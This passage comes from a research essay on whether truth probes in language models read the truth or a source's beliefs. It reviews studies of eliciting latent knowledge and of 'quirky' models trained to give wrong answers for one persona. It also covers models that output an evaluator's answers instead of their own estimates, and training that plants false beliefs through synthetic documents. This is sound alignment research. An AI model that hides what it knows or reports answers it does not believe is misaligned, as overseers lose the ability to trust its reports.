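bits on average. That is one bit when half the examples are correct and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Small networks learned to separate the two kinds even when 99.9% of examples were correct. When all of them were, so that the separation could save nothing, networks whose parameters were all free to change did not learn it. A more restricted network did, which suggests that training sometimes produces such a signal as a by-product. The premise that training keeps only what helps is therefore roughly right but not exact.

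The effect also appears in a real model, Llama-3-8B. Ravfogel and colleagues gave it either two true or two false sentences, followed by an unfinished factual sentence. The probability of the correct ending was about 4.5 times lower after the false sentences.

However, "true" in the simplified setting means the answer that occurs most often in training, so a signal for "what reliable sources usually state" would save exactly as many bits. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose an explanation that depends even more directly on the source of a text. They suggest that truthful writers share recognisable features, and that a model infers from a passage whether it comes from such a writer. They found that a probe could predict, before the model generated an answer, whether the answer would be truthful, and that training a model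 on one set of facts made it more truthful on unrelated topics. Both findings fit a model that has learned to imitate reliable people. This training pressure explains why probes for truth work on ordinary statements, but it gives no reason to expect them to work where reliable people are wrong.

### What the formal results prove

Friedl and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to study when training produces honest answers. These are graphs of causes and effects that also include an AI's decisions, the information available for each decision, and the quantity that training rewards. One of their results supports the sceptical argument, and another counts against it.

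One argument builds on a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt. They proved that an AI that keeps choosing the best action however its environment changes must have learned something close to the environment's true causal structure. Suppose a weather station's wind gauge jams and always reports no wind. An AI whose reward depends on the actual wind has to stop relying on the gauge and estimate the wind from the other measurements, so it must represent the wind separately from the reading. If the AI is capable enough and has enough information to settle a question, its best guess will be correct, and rewarding true answers then amounts to rewarding honest ones.

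Applied to text, the theorem points to a gap in the screening-off argument, because beliefs screen off truth only when the beliefs are given. A model that had to predict what people would write after new instruments, censorship or a change in research methods would need to represent the facts separately from the opinions, because such changes alter how opinions depend on facts. But the theorem assumes optimal choices under every possible change, which no actual training set demands. Some such changes have occurred in history, so a model trained on text from several centuries has more reason to separate fact from opinion than one trained on text from a single year.

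In the other result, an evaluator rewards the AI's answers and sometimes makes mistakes during training. If the mistakes follow a pattern that the AI can learn, every fully capable AI will end up giving the evaluator's answers instead of its own best guesses. If the mistakes are random, rewarding the evaluator's answers may still encourage honesty. This matches what Krestnikov found in text, where models partly resisted random errors but didn't resist most of the consistent ones.

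In text prediction, the writer takes the evaluator's place, because the model gets a low loss by matching what the writer wrote, including systematic errors. The theorem therefore predicts that a very capable model will output expert belief. It does not imply that the model lacks a truth variable, since in this framework the AI may have an accurate picture of the world and still give the evaluator's answer. Friedl and colleagues likewise prove only that no training method that depends on an AI's behavior can guarantee honesty. They suggest future work on interpretability methods, which look inside a model.

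### Whether the truth would be easy to read

Looking inside a model helps only if the model represents the truth in a form that a probe can find. Burns expected much stronger models to represent the truth, based on two claims.

- Imagine a prompt that lists very hard questions with their correct answers. No human knows these answers, but the model can work them out. Burns expected a good enough predictor to continue with correct answers to further questions of the same kind.
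- If it does, he argued, it will learn to represent whether a statement is true, because this is a property of the speaker that helps to predict what comes next. Current models represent the sentiment of a passage for the same reason.

He added that it might be necessary to prompt or train the model so that it allows for a truthful speaker who knows more than any human. (He also proposed to tell such a signal from human opinion by its confidence on questions people cannot answer.)

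This replies directly to the sceptical argument by describing a writer whose beliefs are as good as the model's own. To predict that writer, the model would have to use its own best estimate. But no human could have written such text, so training on human writing does not directly reward this behavior. Burns was relying on the model to generalize from passages in which ordinary experts answer correctly, and those passages fit a model that tracks what an expert would say as well as they fit one that tracks the truth.

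Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original report on eliciting latent knowledge, accepted the first claim and, on a suitable meaning of "represent", the second. A model that can produce true answers when a prompt calls for them contains the truth in some sense, but a probe may need a complicated computation to extract it. He thought the important question was whether "report the truth" is simpler to decode than "minimize loss", which means using everything the model has learned to give whatever answer training would reward. If so, a method that favors simple probes should find the truth; otherwise, it will find the answer that people would have approved.

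Christiano gave this hypothesis better than even odds, at least for models somewhat beyond human level. Burns put his own version at about 75 to 80%, though most of that probability came from the possibility of adjusting the model to make the hypothesis true. Both were guesses about models that did not yet exist. Christiano also said he was much less clear about why a model whose understanding went beyond that of humans would have simple representations of claims in ordinary language.

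The hypothesis can fail in known ways. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a contest for methods of eliciting latent knowledge. One family of proposals would compress the AI's internal state until it could be used to answer questions about the world but not to predict what a human would believe. The counterexample was a compressed state built by simulating the human, which copies the human's mistakes. It can be smaller than an honest one because it can leave out every detail that means nothing to a human. The Alignment Research Center was not sure that such a compression was computationally feasible. In practice, it expected the best compression to use something like direct translation of the facts in some places and something more like imitation of humans in others.

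## Experiments that set truth against a chosen opinion

Researchers can test whether a probe tracks truth or opinion by choosing the opinion themselves. They can write a character's view into the prompt or train a model on documents that assert something false, then check whether the probe's output matches the truth or the opinion where the two disagree. Since 2023, experiments of both kinds have shown that signals that seem to track truth on ordinary statements can easily be made to track something else.

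### A character's opinion in the prompt

Farquhar and colleagues tested contrast-consistent search, the label-free method that looks for opposite readings on the "yes" and "no" versions of a question. They first proved that truth is far from the only thing that satisfies it. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it has an even number of words, and let h be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if not. A probe that outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h has a loss of

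(h + (1 − h) − 1)² + min(h, 1 − h)² = 0,

which is the lowest possible. The theorem does not imply that training will find such a probe, or that a simple linear probe can express it. But it means the formula gives no reason to expect truth over whatever else stands out in the activations.

Farquhar and colleagues then ran the method on film reviews, using Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. The probes had to classify each review as positive or negative, and the researchers ran each method 50 times with different random seeds. In the first test, they added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to chance (50%), and many of the probes sorted the prompts perfectly by which of the two words had been added.

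The second test used an opinion instead of nonsense words. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and a statement after each review gave her opinion of it as positive or negative, again chosen at random. Contrast-consistent search and two other label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. A probe fitted with correct labels still predicted the sentiment well, so that information was available.

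The third test comes closest to a source variable. The prompt showed Alice sorting short texts by topic and answering wrongly whenever the topic was a company, because she was an anti-capitalist. She never gave her opinion on the text in question, so to match her answer, a probe needed a signal for what she would say. The contrast-consistent probes differed only in their random starting point, but on texts about companies, almost half gave Alice's answer and the rest gave the right one. The two other label-free methods mostly gave the right answer.

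The anti-capitalist Alice had little effect on the probes for T5-FLAN-XXL, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, and those probes clearly followed her stated opinions only when the prompt repeated them several times. Farquhar and colleagues also acknowledge that in the second test the probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice, rather than Alice's opinion. That explanation does not apply to the third test, where the prompt stated no opinion to match.

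Burns had hoped that a model would contain only a few truth-like signals, so that researchers could list them and pick out the right one. Farquhar and colleagues disagreed. They argued that representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people helps a model predict internet text, and that each set of beliefs is roughly consistent in the way truth is.

### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

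Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained the opinion into the model's own behavior. They fine-tuned eight open models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of two-choice questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make errors that followed a rule when it contained the name Bob. For example, Bob takes the most populous city in a region for its capital, and he accepts the answer to an addition problem only if its first digit is one too high, so he affirms that 25 + 31 = 66.

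Mallen and colleagues fitted probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. On Alice's prompts the correct answer and the model's output are the same, so a probe could have learned either. They scored each probe by A, the probability that it ranks a random true example above a random false one (0.5 is chance). They then calculated how much of the gap between Bob's unreliable answers and Alice's reliable ones the probe recovered:

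(A − A_floor) / (A_ceiling − A_floor).

The floor is the score of a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling is the score of a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method, a labeled probe that uses both the "true" and "false" versions of a question, recovered 89% of the gap between them. A harder test used probes trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method scored 0.79 there, between a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87, and recovered 75% of the gap.

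Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% in the harder test. It recovered only 15% when trained on all the examples, including Bob's, even though its advantage was supposed to be that it could learn from any kind of unlabeled data.

These results are good evidence that a model can carry the right answer, at least in its middle layers, while giving a wrong one. In later layers, some probes switched to matching the model's output. The models apparently carried Bob's answers too, since probes fitted to his answers on his prompts did not simply follow the output when the name changed to Alice.

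It is less clear what the persistent signal on Alice's side represents. Before running the experiments, Mallen and colleagues wrote down a "Chameleon" hypothesis, in which a model keeps one central representation in all contexts and adjusts its output to suit the speaker. They described the central representation as truth "or some typical persona(s)". Their data cannot distinguish the two, because any competent person would agree with Alice about sums and capitals. They doubt that a model keeps a running estimate of the beliefs of every individual, such as the actress Jennifer Aniston. An estimate of what informed people believe seems much more plausible, since it would help predict a large share of all text.

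They also describe a case they did not test, in which a model always relies on something other than truth, and the two differ only on questions that people cannot check. A source variable for experts would behave this way. Mallen and colleagues built an alarm that separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with a score of 0.95 by detecting activations unlike those on Alice's easy questions. It would miss a model that follows experts everywhere, because that model's activations would show no such change.

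### A professor's answer and a politician's leaning

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, repeated the test with more realistic distractions and a wider range of methods. They used Llama 3.1 8B without any assistant training. None of the methods had correct labels for the task itself:

- In prompting methods, the model judges a claim directly, sometimes after seeing examples labeled with its own earlier guesses.
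- Label-free probes include contrast-consistent search and principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the activations vary most.
- An easy-to-hard probe learns from labeled comparisons between numbers, and the researcher then applies it to the harder task.
- Combined methods train one probe on both kinds of data, or pool the scores of 128 or 256 probes.

The first task used school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the model had to judge which was better. Canavan and colleagues then added a line in which a professor gives the answer from one of the two solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Changing the punctuation of one solution instead shifted most methods' accuracy by no more than 5 points, and changing its tense shifted it by no more than 2.

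The drop does not conclusively show that the methods stopped tracking the model's own estimate. A professor's answer is evidence, and nothing in the prompt indicates that this professor is right only half the time. A small model that has to judge a solution without writing out any working may well be unsure of the arithmetic, and then it makes sense to favour the professor's answer. M may therefore have changed, in which case even a perfect probe for M would have lost accuracy. This is less of a worry with Alice's film reviews, because the review usually makes the sentiment obvious.

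The second task used LIAR, a collection of statements from the fact-checking website PolitiFact. Each statement has one label for factual correctness and another for political leaning, and the two are uncorrelated. When the question in the prompt was whether a statement was left-wing, every method's predictions agreed more with the leaning labels than with the correctness labels, as they should. When the question was whether the statement was factually correct, every method except the pooled PCA probes still agreed more with the leaning labels. Even the easy-to-hard probe did so, although it was trained only on comparisons between numbers.

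Political leaning is not a belief about whether a statement is true, so this result is better evidence about distraction than about source variables. An 8-billion-parameter model may also not know whether many of the statements are correct. The failures still matter in practice. Canavan and colleagues could see them because they had labels, but people want to use these methods on questions for which nobody has labels, where the same failure would go unnoticed.

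### False facts planted by training

An opinion in a prompt competes with everything the model learned in training. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) changed the training instead. For each of 24 false claims, they had a language model write roughly 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, as if the claim were true. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages, one claim at a time.

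To test whether the model represented a planted claim as true, the researchers fitted a standard probe to 200 true and false answers to general-knowledge questions. They counted the planting as successful only if the probe classified the planted claim as true and the original fact as false. By this measure, planting succeeded for most claims, and the exceptions were claims that blatantly contradicted basic knowledge.

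They also ran a stricter test on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, planting 20 false and 20 true claims and adding 20 topics on which they planted nothing. They trained a probe to separate true from false on 59 of the 60 topics, with the planted falsehoods labeled as false, and tested it on the one left out. If any single direction marked planted falsehoods in general, this probe should have found it.

| Kind of planted claim | Example | Standard probe | Stricter probe |
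|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly marked true | Missed all of them |
| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly marked true | Missed 3 of 5 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane | Mostly marked true | Detected |
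| Blatant falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often resisted | Detected |

The standard probe also marked most of the false claims as true when Slocum and colleagues merely asserted them in a persuasive prompt, without training the model on them. But the prompted model often dropped a claim when challenged. When told that it had just been trained on something false, it correctly answered that Kansas voters had rejected an abortion amendment in 2022, while the model trained on the documents still answered that the amendment had passed. This suggests that a standard truth probe partly detects what the current context presents as true.

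Claims planted by training held up much better. Qwen3-32B, a model built to reason at length, rarely rejected them even when told to look for contradictions. Blatant falsehoods were the exception. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The probability the model assigned to a claim before training explained roughly 60% of the variation in the training's success on most measures.

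The authority of the documents hardly mattered. Slocum and colleagues rewrote them to cite famous institutions, invented ones or none at all, and the planted beliefs were about equally strong. They also put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false, but this weakened belief only in the blatantly false claims. A model carefully estimating either the truth or what the best-informed writer would say should have discounted such documents. Consistent repetition seems to have influenced the models more than either estimate did. The result fits Krestnikov's small models, which followed whichever consistent rule was more frequent.

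The planted events after the cutoff are the closest parallel to an error shared by all of a model's training text, because nothing in the model's earlier training contradicted them. Even the stricter probe could not distinguish these claims from true ones. A model trained only on text that shares a plausible error will therefore probably represent the error as true, and a probe that detects this is working correctly. In the earlier notation, M matches S, and both differ from T.

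An error that clashes with the rest of a model's knowledge may leave a trace, as the blatant claims did. But Slocum and colleagues found that trace by giving the probe labels showing which planted claims were false, and nobody could supply those labels for an error that everyone shares. The trace may also reflect something other than disbelief, because the synthetic documents used words of surprise unusually often and the stricter probe appears to have relied partly on signals for how normal or unexpected something is.

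Planting also gives no independent check on what a model believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that researchers have to verify a planted belief with the same methods they would use for any other belief. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes a newer method, a single round of training after which a model treats new claims in its prompt more like things it has learned. This method works nearly as well as planting each claim separately on some tests but falls short on others.

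### Where the best-informed writer stands

None of these experiments puts the best-informed writer on the wrong side while leaving the model able to know better.

| Experiment | What competes with truth | Position of the best-informed writer |
|---|---|---|
| Farquhar and colleagues | Alice's opinion | Agrees with the truth |
| Mallen and colleagues | Bob's errors | Agrees with the truth |
| Canavan and colleagues, mathematics | A professor's answer | Agrees with the truth |
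| Canavan and colleagues, politics | Political leaning | Agrees with the truth, as far as fact-checkers can tell |
| Slocum and colleagues, established facts | A planted claim | Agrees with the truth in the old text and with the claim in the new |
| Slocum and colleagues, events after the cutoff | A planted claim | Agrees with the claim in all the text on the subject |

In the first four rows T equals S, so a probe that ignores the opinions of Alice, Bob and the professor may be tracking either one. These experiments are much better at ruling methods out than at confirming them. If a label-free probe follows a fictional film critic's opinion, it does not dependably track truth or expert belief, but a probe that ignores her opinion would still need further tests. In the last two rows, the training that changes what writers say also changes the model's evidence about what is true, so M and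 S change together.

A researcher could try to build the missing case with synthetic documents in which every author asserts a falsehood but also reports measurements that refute it, so that a capable reader could work out the truth. If a probe's output matched the measurements instead of the assertion, that would be evidence for a truth variable. The opposite result would be hard to interpret, because models absorbed most planted claims even from documents openly labeled as false, and they might absorb this one whatever the measurements implied. That would be an effect of brief training on thousands of repetitive documents, and might not show much about how a model treats expert opinion learned in ordinary training.

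## Events after the training cutoff

Most events after a model's training cutoff fail as tests of whether it represents truth or expert belief, because the model has no more evidence about them than the experts did. Such events are plentiful, and their outcomes are usually on record within months. For a model trained only on text from before 1900, they include the whole twentieth century.

### Three classes of later event

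Some statements describe unpredictable outcomes, such as "the home captain won the toss" for a cricket match in August. A careful writer in June would put the chance at 50%, and a model that has read the same text can do no better. S and M are both 0.5, so a probe's output on this statement is not evidence for a truth variable or a source variable.

Other events change a fact. If a prime minister resigns in July, the statement that she holds the office becomes false, but everything written up to June treats it as true. T is 0, and S and M are both close to 1, so a probe that marks the outdated statement as true could be reading either S or M. Telling the model today's date does little to separate the two. A model that learns three years have passed should lower its estimate, since few prime ministers last that long, but an expert would lower theirs by about as much.

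The third class consists of events that people can forecast, such as elections and interest-rate decisions. Experts publish a probability, and a model may reach a different one if it combines evidence that no expert has put together. If the model's number is also the better one, M follows T more closely than S does, and the case meets the conditions for a useful test. (Future facts that follow by calculation, such as eclipses, belong with derivable conclusions.)

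| Class | Example | T | S | M | Can it separate truth from expert belief? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpredictable outcome | Who won the toss | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | No |
| Changed fact | A prime minister who has since resigned | 0 | Near 1 | Near 1 | No |
| Forecastable event | A rate cut in December | 0 or 1 | The experts' probability | May differ from S | Yes, if the difference carries information |

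### When a probe learns the date

Test sets that mix old facts with later events introduce a confound. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. The model gets most questions about famous old facts right and most questions about later events wrong, so "correct" and "before the cutoff" are nearly the same label. The probe can then score well by detecting the year 2025 in the question.

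For *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) wrote 784 questions designed to break this link. Of these, 143 are about well-known facts from before the cutoff, 488 are about later facts, and 153 are about obscure older facts that the models had probably seen in training but were likely to get wrong. One of the obscure ones asks who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. The answer is Rod Steiger, but Qwen3-1.7B, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, confidently named someone else. It answered 62% of the well-known questions correctly, 33% of the obscure ones and 20% of the later ones.

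Kazei fitted probes to the activations at the end of each question, before the model began its answer, and compared them with classifiers that used only the question's words, length, year, subject and difficulty category. For Qwen, the activations added little. The probe for correctness beat the best question-only classifier by 2.4 percentage points over all questions and by 3.0 points on those from before the cutoff, but was 2.5 points worse on the obscure ones. Only the 2.4-point margin held up when Kazei resampled the questions.

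The study also bears on whether models represent the difference between past and future. A probe sorted the questions into before and after the cutoff with 98.2% accuracy, but the question text alone was enough for 94 to 95%, because nearly every later question names a year. Kazei therefore treats the result as a check on the questions and draws no conclusion from it about the model. Better evidence would require questions that mention no dates.

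On PopQA, an existing set of factual questions, the activations of Llama 3.2 3B beat the question-only classifiers by about 25 points, while Qwen's beat them by 4. A larger Qwen model did hardly better than the small one, so the difference probably comes from how the developers trained the models and has little to do with size. Activations can evidently carry information about correctness that the question lacks, but researchers have to show this for each model.

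In a test of truth against expert belief, a probe that gives a low reading to any statement about events after the cutoff will agree with the truth most of the time if most of the listed events never happened. Researchers can remove this advantage by pairing each statement with a rival, such as "the bank cut rates" with "the bank held rates".

### Signals for what a model cannot know

Ideally, a probe would set unpredictable events aside instead of classifying them as true or false. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's third label, "neither", is an obvious candidate for this. It applies when the model's knowledge gives too little support to both a statement and its negation. The cricket toss fits this definition, but so does a well-researched forecast of 55% if the threshold for support is higher. The label therefore covers both having no evidence and having a lot of evidence that is evenly balanced.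 The case of the prime minister who resigned does not fit, because the model's knowledge strongly supports the outdated answer.

It is unclear whether the signal they found extends to later events. Their "neither" statements all use invented words, so the probe may be detecting only that the words are unfamiliar. If so, it might not classify a statement about next year's interest rates as "neither", because all the words in it are familiar.

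One part of their method would still help with later events. They point out that a reading of 0.5 from an ordinary probe is ambiguous, since the model may be uncertain or the probe may not work on that kind of statement. They therefore add conformal prediction, a procedure that returns a set of labels and guarantees that the set contains the right one at a chosen rate. Several labels indicate uncertainty, while an empty set indicates that the statement is too unlike the calibration examples to classify. An empty set is therefore a useful warning when someone applies a probe trained on geography to forecasts.

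Kazei found something closer to a signal for "I cannot know this" in Qwen's refusals. All 147 refusals were on questions about events after the training cutoff, and nearly all opened with a phrase like "As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023". Among the questions about these events that Qwen refused or got wrong, a probe distinguished refusals from wrong answers 9.6 points better than a baseline using the question text.

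Kazei then changed the activations along this direction. Pushing 30 wrong answers toward refusal made nearly all of them begin like refusals, but only about 30% ended as refusals. Pushing 30 refusals in the opposite direction turned most of them into wrong answers. Suppressing refusals therefore revealed no hidden knowledge of later events, as expected if the model had none.

### How model forecasts compare with expert forecasts

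A forecastable event is useful as a test only if the model can add something to the experts' published view, which it usually can't do without recent news. Single models without retrieval forecast at close to chance, according to the summary of earlier work in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026). In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tested a system from the investment firm Bridgewater on 64 questions that were still open on a prediction market, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs. They used the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25. The system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, while the market price scored 0.111.

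When search adds recent articles to the prompt, the model has information from after its training cutoff. For a fair comparison, S should then be the experts' forecast on the day the model makes its own forecast.

With search, the best systems now forecast roughly as well as the best human forecasters. The usual human standard is the superforecaster, someone with a long record of unusually accurate predictions. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, reported the first results from outside teams on ForecastBench, a continuously updated benchmark. Superforecasters still ranked first. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. In preliminary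 results on questions generated from data series such as share prices, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters.

*Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects that the human forecasts all come from a single round in 2024. The objection is fair, and the Forecasting Research Institute lists it among its own caveats. A contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus avoids the problem by using a current team of ten professionals. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which is far from statistically significant. In the second quarter of 2025, the margin was 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot.

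A model can match the experts' accuracy by copying them, so equal accuracy can mislead about whether the model represents truth or expert belief. ForecastBench takes half its questions from prediction markets and normally supplies the market price with them. Dominus (2026) calculated in *The Copier Line* that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the price they were shown, and that none did significantly better after correcting for multiple tests. The benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 on its index without the price, about what constant forecasts of 50% would score. With the price they scored 68.1, but they would have scored 70.9 by repeating it. A model that repeats the price supplies no cases where its forecast differs from the market's, however accurate it is.

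### Measuring what a forecast adds

A better measure is how much the model improves predictions that already use the experts' forecast. Write logit(p) for ln(p / (1 − p)), and let *x* be the signal under test. A researcher fits two formulas to a set of resolved questions:

logit P(T = 1) = a + b · logit(S)

logit P(T = 1) = a + b · logit(S) + c · x

If the second formula gives higher probabilities to what happened on new questions, *x* carries information that the experts' forecast lacks. The improvement is the average gain in the natural logarithm of that probability, measured in nats.

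Suppose experts give a 60% chance to each of many events, and 60% of them happen. Among the half with a high *x*, 75% happen, and among the half with a low *x*, 45% do. Adding *x* then reduces the average penalty from 0.673 to 0.625, a gain of 0.048 nats per question. This shifts the odds by a factor of about 1.05 for one question and e^4.8, or about 120, for 100 questions. Each forecastable event is therefore weak evidence, unlike the ten strong cases considered earlier, and a test needs hundreds of such events.

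Researchers have measured this using the forecasts that models state, and the results disagree. Alur and colleagues tested their system on 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets, where it scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111 (lower is better). The best weighted average of the two gave the system a third of the weight and scored 0.106, so the system contributed something the market had missed, despite being less accurate. *Forecasting Future Language* (2026) found a similar gain on markets about which keywords would come up in companies' earnings calls.

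*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by a group called Vaticinus Research, reports the opposite result from 370,972 forecasts across 25 rounds of ForecastBench. The models' average gain was about 0.001 nats, and it did not grow between 2024 and 2026. At that rate, it would take about 4,800 questions to gather as much evidence as 100 questions gave in the example above. For 23 superforecasters, the gain was about 0.09 nats, though this figure comes from only one round.

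Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the systems. Most of the models in the ForecastBench data answered a fairly simple prompt, while the Bridgewater system ran its own searches and pooled ten forecasts. Vaticinus Research also found somewhat higher gains for outside systems that do their own research, but called the result fragile. If so, these systems are the best place to look for an M that differs usefully from S.

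### Adding a probe to the experts' forecast

To test a truth probe, a researcher would set *x* to the probe's score on a statement such as "the bank will cut rates in December." Repeating the calculation with the model's stated forecast as *x* helps show whether the model had any information to add.

| Stated forecast improves on experts | Probe score improves on experts | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
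| Yes | Yes | The probe carries at least part of the model's own estimate |
| Yes | No | The probe follows the experts' view, or does not work on forecasts |
| No | Yes | The model has information that its stated forecast leaves out |
| No | No | M and S may be equal, so the result decides nothing |

The second row matters most because a source variable would show up there, but the same result could occur if the probe does not work on forecasts. That is a real possibility, since Poulis and colleagues concluded that truth directions are reliable mainly for recalled facts. The researcher can distinguish the two causes by comparing the probe's scores with the experts' probabilities, S. If the scores rise and fall with S but add no information beyond it, the probe is probably reading a source variable. If the scores are unrelated to S, the probe does not work on forecasts.

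The probe also has to be trained on ordinary facts. A probe trained on the outcomes of earlier forecasts might learn that dramatic events seldom happen, and could then improve on the experts without capturing any estimate of the model's own. The formula should also include a classifier that uses only the question text, for the reason Kazei's results show.

Whether a model's activations predict correctness better than its text can depend on how strong the text classifier is. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to predict, from the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning, whether its eventual answer would be correct. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, simple features of the text scored 0.515, a classifier using the words scored 0.641, and the activations scored 0.758. But the activations had no clear advantage over a fine-tuned language model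 that read the same text.

No published study seems to have run the full test with expert forecasts. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) came closest in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. They fitted probes to predict whether a model's own forecast would turn out correct, and compared these probes with the model's stated confidence. For Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a small model specially trained to forecast, both signals scored about 0.76 on the same scale for ranking right answers above wrong ones. The probe's probabilities were more realistic than the model's stated confidence, as answers given with 93% confidence were right only 70% of the time. But rescaling the stated confidence might have fixed that, so the difference isn't evidence that the probe captured extra information.

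For GLM-4.5-Air, a general-purpose model, the probe did rank answers better than the model's stated confidence (0.78 against 0.69). The probe still ranked them better when Sarfati and colleagues removed the cases in which the reasoning had already mentioned a probability. This result resembles the third row of the table, except that the comparison includes no experts.

That gap matters because these models seem to rely on the news articles included in each prompt. Eternis-Forecaster was right 86 to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the eventual answer, but only 26 to 33% when they did not. A probe could therefore do well by detecting whether journalists had already named the likely outcome. Journalists' expectations are a source's view, and the experts' forecast would probably reflect them too. Repeating the study on questions that have a market price would show how much of the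 probe's signal remains after accounting for that price.

### Leaked outcomes

Forecasts on past questions can be scored immediately. But if an outcome leaks to the model, M moves toward T while the experts' recorded forecast stays the same. The probe then outperforms the experts, as it would if it measured a truth variable, so leakage biases the test toward finding one.

Training data are one way a model can learn the outcome of an event after its stated cutoff, since stated cutoffs are often inexact. Some researchers try to keep this knowledge out of the answers by telling the model to use only what it knew before a certain date. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested this instruction on nine models with 470 resolved Metaculus questions and found that it did not make them do equally well on questions resolved before and after their cutoffs. The instruction would probably be even less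 useful in an experiment with probes, because a model that followed it perfectly in its answers might still represent the outcome in its activations.

Search results can also leak the outcome. Alur and colleagues give the example of a system that has to forecast, as of July 2024, whether Alphabet's share price will reach $190 by December. Even with a date limit, a search for "Google stock price analysis" can return a page that gives the result, because the date a page was published or last updated is hard to establish. They estimated that about 1.65% of their search results contained a leak. Removing every response that their detector flagged changed the Brier score by only 0.17%.

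An effect that small hardly changes average accuracy, but it could be much larger than the added information being measured. Suppose the outcome leaks completely on one question in 100, and the experts gave even odds on that question. The leak adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, on that question and about 0.007 nats on average, seven times the gain that Vaticinus Research measured for ordinary models. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of recent analyses, gives leakage as a reason to distrust papers that claim superforecaster-level results on already-resolved questions.

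The safest approach is to save the activations before the event happens. This is easy with an open model whose weights are fixed. A researcher can run it on unresolved questions, store the probe's scores with that day's market prices, and wait for the outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round of superforecaster predictions for autumn 2026, which would provide a second set of expert forecasts. A researcher who can't wait could use questions that resolved after the model's release and turn off search, but then the model would also lack the news that made it a good forecaster.

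### A writer who already knows the result

These cases separate truth only from the beliefs of experts who had to forecast. A source variable for later writers would still match the truth about as well as a truth variable does, because those writers know the result.

An experimenter must know an event's outcome to score the test, and a writer working on the same day could know it too. So if the writer's date is left open, some writer will agree with the truth on every event the test can use.

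How much this matters depends on how reliably people report events. Let *m* be the chance that later writers miss an event that happened, and *f* the chance that they report one that did not. The model's estimate that they will report the event is

R = M(1 − m) + (1 − M)f.

For a central bank's decision, *m* and *f* are almost zero, so R nearly equals M and a signal for one is about as useful as a signal for the other. For a concealed event, *m* could be 0.9. If the model is 80% sure the event happened and *f* is zero, R is only 0.08, and a probe that reads R will mark a probable event as false. This is the same problem as in the stolen diamond case, and a probe could pass every test on public events and still fail on concealed ones.

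A researcher can at least test whether a signal depends on the writer's date. The statement "the central bank cuts rates at its December meeting" could appear in one document dated November and another dated January. When the date changes from November to January, a signal for what a writer would say should move from S to R, while a truth variable should stay at M because the date alone is no evidence of what the bank decided. These predictions differ only where M and S differ, so the experiment needs the same events on which the model improves on the experts. Probe readings also shift with context for unrelated reasons, and changing the date above statements about where cities are would measure that shift.

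## Overturned consensus in models that have read the correction

For most overturned beliefs, the training data of current language models includes both texts that assume the belief and texts that correct it. Models have been trained on Victorian physics that relies on the aether, for example, and on later work explaining why physicists abandoned it. Today's experts accept these corrections, so tests using overturned beliefs can distinguish a representation of truth from one of past expert belief, but not from one of current expert belief.

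The source variable therefore has to be split by date. Let S-then be the model's estimate of what the best-informed writer of the period would say, and S-now its estimate of what the best-informed writer at the training cutoff would say. Cholera, as a physician of 1840 understood it, provides an example of each combination:

| Statement | T | S-then | S-now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cholera causes severe diarrhoea | 1 | Near 1 | Near 1 |
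| A microbe causes cholera | 1 | Near 0 | Near 1 |
| Bad air causes cholera | 0 | Near 1 | Near 0 |
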